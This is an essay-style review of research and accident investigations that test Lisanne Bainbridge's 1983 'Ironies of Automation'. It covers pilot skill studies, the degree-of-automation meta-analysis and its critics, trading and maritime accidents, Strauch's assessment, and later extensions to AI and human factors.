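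These results narrow Bainbridge's argument about skill. She expected an operator taking over to misjudge how far and when to move the controls, but these pilots had mostly kept the ability to judge this. Her argument that people lose access to knowledge they do not use holds up better, but Casner and his colleagues did not test the same pilots before and after years of automated flying, so the errors do not directly measure loss. Pilots who flew by hand every day might also have failed to handle some of the faults.

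The researchers found a clue about the cause. About every two minutes, they asked pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stick shaker more often (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots may keep their skills if they follow what the automation is doing. This is a hypothesis, because the study had only 16 pilots and couldn't show whether the mind-wandering or the poor performance came first. The researchers also doubted whether people could keep their minds on a system that seldom fails. They warned that their reassuring result about hand-flying applies to pilots who had once mastered it. It gives no reassurance about Bainbridge's later generations, who might never master it.

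### Does more automation make failures worse?

Casner's pilots flew with particular systems on or off. Other researchers asked whether the harm increases as the computer does more, which requires a way to rank automated systems. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a model in 2000 that gives a separate level of automation to each of four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a computer in a chemical plant might diagnose a leak by itself but leave the response to the operator. The model classifies systems and does not test any of Bainbridge's claims, but it made the leftover tasks Bainbridge described easier to specify, because a designer can see at which stages the operator still has something to do.

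Later researchers combined the stages and levels into a single "degree of automation", which rises when a computer does more within a stage or takes over a later one. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues used it in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary) of 18 earlier experiments to test what they called the lumberjack effect. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) explain the name with the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". The predicted effect is that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails.

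The 2014 analysis supported both halves. The team ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then measured how well the rankings matched on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance after people had to resume the task by hand (nine experiments). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29), though four of the 11 experiments that measured it found no effect and two found the opposite. The harm was greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90.

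This broadly supports Bainbridge's argument about manual take-over, and the team cited her among the earlier sources for the idea that automation can both help and hurt. As with Endsley and Kaber's experiment, the evidence bears more on working storage than on fading skill. It also casts doubt on whether a middle level of automation can avoid the trade-off. The team found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without the drawbacks, and advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever take-over matters.

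The numbers are less precise than they look because few of the original papers reported the size of their effects. The team instead ranked conditions by whether the differences between them were statistically significant, and treated the other differences as ties. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts.

### The challenge from the control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, thought the evidence for the lumberjack effect too weak to apply to complex workplaces. They had already argued, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, that scales of automation might have little value for designers. To test the effect, they studied expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Crews tested the plant's pressure relief system using a computerised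 procedure system, which either left the work to them or automated it to one of three higher degrees. When a valve then failed to close, crews handled the fault no worse after working with more automation, and they scored higher on a measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure, because the broken valve was part of the plant and the procedure system kept working. A computer that helps people manage faults might well help more when it does more, as long as it does not fail too. This objection is strong, and it limits what the experiment can show about Bainbridge's argument, since the operator she worried about takes over because the automation has failed or reached its limits. But operators also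 have to deal with broken valves while their computers are working, and the result is encouraging for those cases.

They also objected to measuring situation awareness by asking operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Knowing which readings matter may be part of Bainbridge's working storage, but an operator also needs to know the valve's position to plan a response. The critics also objected that Jamieson and Skraaning had not measured routine performance, so could not compare it with performance in a failure, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted these reports because the operators' performance did not suffer.

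Wickens and colleagues accepted the criticism that their meta-analysis included few real operators, and said it was an open question whether the model applied to complex workplaces. *Impact of Automation*, another study in a more realistic setting, by Balfe and colleagues, had also produced results favourable to automation. People reported less workload as the level of automation rose, during disruptions as well as normal running, and their performance varied least at the highest level. This counts against any general claim that automation stops helping when people are busiest. To test Bainbridge's argument about take-over in a control room, researchers would need to make the procedure system itself give experienced crews a wrong instruction, or stop working halfway through a procedure, and compare how the crews recover at each degree of automation.

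## Anniversary reviews, citation counts and Strauch's assessment

### How often researchers cite the paper

In early November 2016, Strauch searched Google Scholar for his review and found 1,800 works that cited "Ironies of Automation". He found 564 for Wiener and Curry's cockpit paper and 488 for a 1990 paper by Donald Norman, who blamed automation's problems on poor feedback rather than "over-automation". Ten new works citing Bainbridge's paper had appeared in the previous two weeks. At that rate the paper would gain about 260 citations a year, compared with an average of about 55 a year since 1983, though two weeks is a short sample.

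Bainbridge's paper had far more citations than the two Strauch compared it with, but it is not the most cited on the subject. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on the use and misuse of automation, which Strauch's comparison leaves out, had 3,002 citations in 2026 on Crossref, a registry where publishers record the references in their publications. Bainbridge's had 1,448. These figures can't be combined with Strauch's, which come from Google Scholar, because Google Scholar also counts theses, reports and other documents that publishers may never register. That helps explain why Bainbridge's total was higher on Google Scholar in 2016 than on Crossref ten years later.

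Strauch attributes the paper's influence to its brevity as well as its generality and timing. He thinks a short paper made the argument accessible to a wider and more influential audience, and that the ironies were so basic to automation that researchers and practitioners could hardly miss them. He offers these explanations as guesses and suspects that a combination of them is right. Brevity can't be essential, since Parasuraman and Riley's paper was also influential and runs to 24 pages. Generality is a more plausible explanation because both papers deal with automation in general.

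The paper is also known well outside human factors. Jones adapted its title for an article on law and policy, *The Ironies of Automation Law* (2015). Bainbridge has heard from relatives that people cite her paper in work on autonomous vehicles and on recognising protein structures, and she has seen it mentioned in the same sentence as toddler gates. She is less sure what became of her other main themes, including the idea that people doing complex tasks think in cycles that depend on context and do not simply turn inputs into outputs. Her concept of working storage is part of that theme.

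### Aviation, trading and cloud computing

In *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, published thirty years after Bainbridge's conference talk, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from aviation, financial trading and cloud computing to examine whether designers had dealt with her ironies. They found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. They concluded that greater dependence on technology calls for more skilled and better-practised people as the last line of defence.

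They also described a new irony in cloud computing, where companies rent computing power over the internet. Cheaper computing can make systems less dependable, because developers may bypass company procedures to use it. Unlike Bainbridge's ironies, which arise from the tasks automation leaves to an operator, this one arises from how people acquire the technology. Baxter and colleagues acknowledged that relying on published or reported cases made it hard to tell how widespread any of these problems were.

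In a follow-up on financial trading, *Flying by the seat of their pants*, Baxter and Cartlidge (2013) applied Bainbridge's argument to high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares and often hold them for only a fraction of a second. Bainbridge had argued that an operator cannot check a computer's decisions in real time, and the difference in speed is extreme in this kind of trading. A person takes about 150 to 200 milliseconds to respond to a simple sound or light. The fastest trades took about 10 microseconds, so a computer could make 15,000 to 20,000 trades one after another before its supervisor reacted.

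One of their cases is Knight Capital, a large American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The exact cause was uncertain, but they found Nanex Research's analysis the most convincing. According to Nanex, Knight had accidentally put its test software on the live exchange, where it repeatedly bought shares at the higher price and sold them at the lower one. The test software did not report profits and losses, so the traders had no sign that anything was wrong. The case illustrates why Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously.

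In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of the loss within about 20. Prices stabilised only after an automatic mechanism at a Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds. Bainbridge had recommended this kind of automatic response for failures that unfold within seconds. Her suggestion that operators take manual control for part of each shift would be little use here, because nobody can trade by hand at that speed.

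Baxter and Cartlidge inferred from Bainbridge's argument that traders' skills were probably out of date, but they had no measurements of how those skills change. They did report one relevant laboratory experiment, by Cartlidge and Dave Cliff, in which people traded alongside computer programs. A bug made the programs trade at prices far from the expected level, and nobody noticed until the researchers analysed the data afterwards, even though the market was very simple.

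### The cruise ship Crown Princess

The fullest assessment of Bainbridge's paper is Strauch's, which appeared online in 2017 and in print in 2018. Strauch joined the National Transportation Safety Board in 1983, the year she published, and spent his career there investigating aviation and marine accidents and managing and training other investigators until he retired in 2016. He calls his article a tribute, and much of it compares her text with accidents, several of which he helped investigate.

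The closest match is an accident aboard the cruise ship Crown Princess off Florida on July 18, 2006. The captain and the staff captain had switched on a navigation system that steers the ship along a chosen course. They entered a sea-state setting that did not match the actual conditions, and the ship began "wandering all over the place". Alarms showed that it had reached its turning limit. To silence them, the officers raised the limit, which allowed larger rudder movements and made the wandering worse. About 17 minutes after first switching the system on, they handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge.

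Within minutes the turns grew much larger. The second mate did not know about the settings, so he switched the system off and steered by hand. His corrections made each swing bigger than the last until the ship heeled 24 degrees. The two senior officers ran back and steadied the ship. The accident injured 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

Strauch is right that the second mate's situation closely matches Bainbridge's account of an operator who takes over, makes the process oscillate and cannot tell why. The mate also lacked working storage, because he had not helped choose the settings and believed the ship was on course.

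But Bainbridge expected operators to lose control partly because their manual skill had faded, and Strauch gives no evidence of how well the mate could steer before the accident or how often he practised. The navigation system was working and followed the officers' settings. Investigators named those settings as a contributing cause, along with poor training in the system and the officers' failure to steady the ship before leaving. A proper handover might have helped the mate more than extra steering practice.

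### Other accidents in Strauch's review

In February 1985, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to San Francisco lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot kept the aircraft on course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The crew recovered control seconds before the aircraft would have hit the sea. Strauch uses the case to illustrate Bainbridge's remarks about how long people can keep watching instruments. The case better fits her warning that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, because the autopilot's corrections hid how close it was to its limit.

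In a passage of the 1983 paper that has received less attention, Bainbridge wrote that an operator who calls a supervisor for help may gain little, because the supervisor may be out of practice too. The rupture of an oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010 illustrates this. When alarms sounded in the pipeline's control room, the operators took them for a harmless gap in the flow of oil. They called in supervisors, who accepted the mistaken diagnosis. Operators restarted the pumps twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, which pushed more oil out of the break. They did not learn of the rupture for over 17 hours. Strauch shows that the supervisors failed, but does not show that they failed because they were out of practice.

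He then describes three landings in which pilots left their airspeed to an autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, and did not monitor it properly:

| Accident | Speed selected | Actual speed | What the autothrottle did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, New York, 1984 | 155 knots | About 30 knots too fast | Malfunctioned | Ran off the runway; 11 minor injuries |
| Boeing 737, Amsterdam, 2009 | 144 knots | Fell to 107 knots | Malfunctioned | Crashed; nine people died |
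| Boeing 777, San Francisco, 2013 | 132 knots | About 20 knots too slow | Stopped controlling speed after a pilot reduced thrust | Hit the edge of the runway; three people died |

The 2013 crew did not know that the autothrottle could stop controlling speed in this way. According to Strauch, Boeing had not told its customers, and the airline's instructors did not know about it either. The airline also told pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged them from flying by hand even occasionally, the opposite of what Bainbridge had recommended.

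### The ironies Strauch added

Strauch considers the repetition of the airspeed error itself ironic. The aviation industry circulates accident reports worldwide so that crews will not repeat one another's mistakes, yet this error recurred over nearly 30 years.

He also argues that automation can hide a lack of skill that was there from the start. In 1994 a small airliner crashed in light snow while approaching Columbus, Ohio. Its captain had failed two qualifying flight examinations before passing each on a second attempt. A training director at another airline estimated that only about 2 percent of its pilots failed such tests. A colleague said that the captain usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches. This aircraft's autopilot did not control airspeed, and for at least 90 days the captain had been flying in clear weather, when the view outside makes speed easier to judge. In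 the snow, the captain let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled. Bainbridge had worried that good operators would lose their skill, whereas in this case automation had hidden the weakness of a pilot who was never highly skilled.

Another of Strauch's ironies is that operators can turn a small problem into a disaster by using automation to solve it. He cites two airliners that hit mountains, one near Kathmandu in 1992 and one at Cali in 1995, while their crews were trying to sort out their route on the flight computer. He thinks pilots of less automated aircraft would quite possibly have noticed where they were. This is hard to establish from two crashes, and Strauch himself credits automatic terrain warnings with making such collisions less common.

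Strauch's last addition concerns training. Designers keep adding functions, and companies have little financial reason to teach more than regulators require, so operators can qualify without understanding the whole system. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that in many cases pilots "train themselves" while flying passengers. On the Crown Princess, the captain was trying to learn the navigation system from the staff captain, who knew less about it than he believed. Strauch therefore wants designers to show that each function beyond what operators need improves operators' performance.

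### What the accidents can show

Strauch does not expect anyone to resolve the ironies soon. Developers cannot guarantee that a system is free of faults, so regulators and the public will keep demanding that people be available to step in, and those people will make errors of their own. He thinks it more useful to ask how well designers and managers have dealt with the ironies and how safely automated systems operate.

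Strauch's own answer is fairly encouraging. When Bainbridge published, two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. When Strauch wrote, the country's most recent fatal accident involving a passenger jet was in 2013. He also reports falling accident rates at chemical refineries and nuclear power stations, and credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. Some of the improvement came from automation itself, such as systems that warn pilots of terrain, storms and other aircraft. None of this refutes Bainbridge, who argued that automation makes the operator's remaining work harder, not that automated systems have more accidents overall.

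The accidents show that the pattern Bainbridge described occurs, but not how often. Strauch chose them knowing how they had ended, and if the second mate had steadied the ship, there would probably have been no accident report to compare with her paper. To estimate the risk, researchers would also need to count how often operators took over successfully and how often automation prevented an accident. Strauch mentions a possible source for some of these counts, the flight recorder data that airlines now examine from ordinary flights to find problems such as steep descents. The same data could show how often crews let their speed drift and then corrected it.

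Strauch's claims about influence have a similar weakness. He sees the paper's impact in eight areas of research, including out-of-the-loop performance, complacency and the loss of skill. Some of the researchers he names, such as Parasuraman and Riley, did cite Bainbridge. But for the loss of skill he points to the airline pilot study by Casner and colleagues, who did not cite her. He sees her influence in US guidelines on automated vehicles too, and quotes a passage saying that such a vehicle must convey its intentions to the driver, but a regulator could easily reach that conclusion without having read her.

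### The dispute over Rasmussen

Strauch names Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, as probably the most important influence on Bainbridge. Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of behaviour: skill-based, which is practised and automatic; rule-based, which follows a known procedure; and knowledge-based, which involves reasoning about an unfamiliar problem. He published his best-known paper on the scheme in 1983. Strauch presents Bainbridge as extending this work to automated systems, and cites her sentence about the change from "knowledge-based thinking" to "reflex" reaction.

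Bainbridge was "horrified" to read this. On her website she writes that she learned her methods at Oxford between 1962 and 1964 in the research group of Ted Crossman, who studied how people ran industrial processes. She developed her own ideas about how to model thinking in her doctoral research, completed in 1972. She says she was well known for criticising Rasmussen's models for leaving out how people build up an overview of a changing situation, look for the information they need and think ahead. She adds that she was often too polite to name him in print.

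The 1983 reference list contains some evidence for each side. Bainbridge cites a 1979 report by Rasmussen, a 1981 paper he wrote with Morten Lind, and seven chapters, one of them her own, from a book he edited with William Rouse. She had clearly read his work and used research from his circle. Crossman's name does not appear in the list, but her account of experienced and inexperienced operators cites a 1974 book that reprints several of his group's studies.

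Bainbridge's use of these sources supports her account more than Strauch's. She discusses Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour mainly in a section on computer displays, where she doubts that operators under time pressure could use a different display for each. The sentence Strauch quotes is part of that criticism. He then links it to her statement that "reliable automatic response is necessary", which he takes to mean that operators need well-practised reactions. That statement comes from another section, on failures too fast for a person to handle, and refers to an automatic response by the machine. For working storage, which is central to her argument about take-over, she cites her own 1975 paper. The 1983 text therefore supports her recollections on this point, although she is an interested party and was recalling events many years later.

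### Later versions of the irony

In 2017 Endsley described an "automation conundrum". As Strauch quotes her, the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to and be able to take over. This is narrower than Bainbridge's argument, since it leaves out designers' mistakes and the effects of a job that is boring but carries responsibility. It is also easier to test, because it predicts that the problem grows as automation increases. Endsley thought designers could reduce the problem by improving displays and choosing carefully how much to automate.

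Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argued that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI and added five ironies specific to it. Endsley reasoned that AI creates new difficulties for the people who work with it because it takes over cognitive tasks. Bainbridge had begun to examine these difficulties in a 1990 paper on expert systems. She now calls that paper "primitive in many ways", but says it warned that there would be problems.

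Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, applied Bainbridge's idea to her own field. They argued that variability in how people work is an indispensable asset, and that few of the usual human factors solutions would work without it. Bainbridge's example of written procedures fits their argument. An organisation may introduce procedures to make operators behave consistently, but no procedure covers every case, so the organisation still depends on operators who know when to depart from them.
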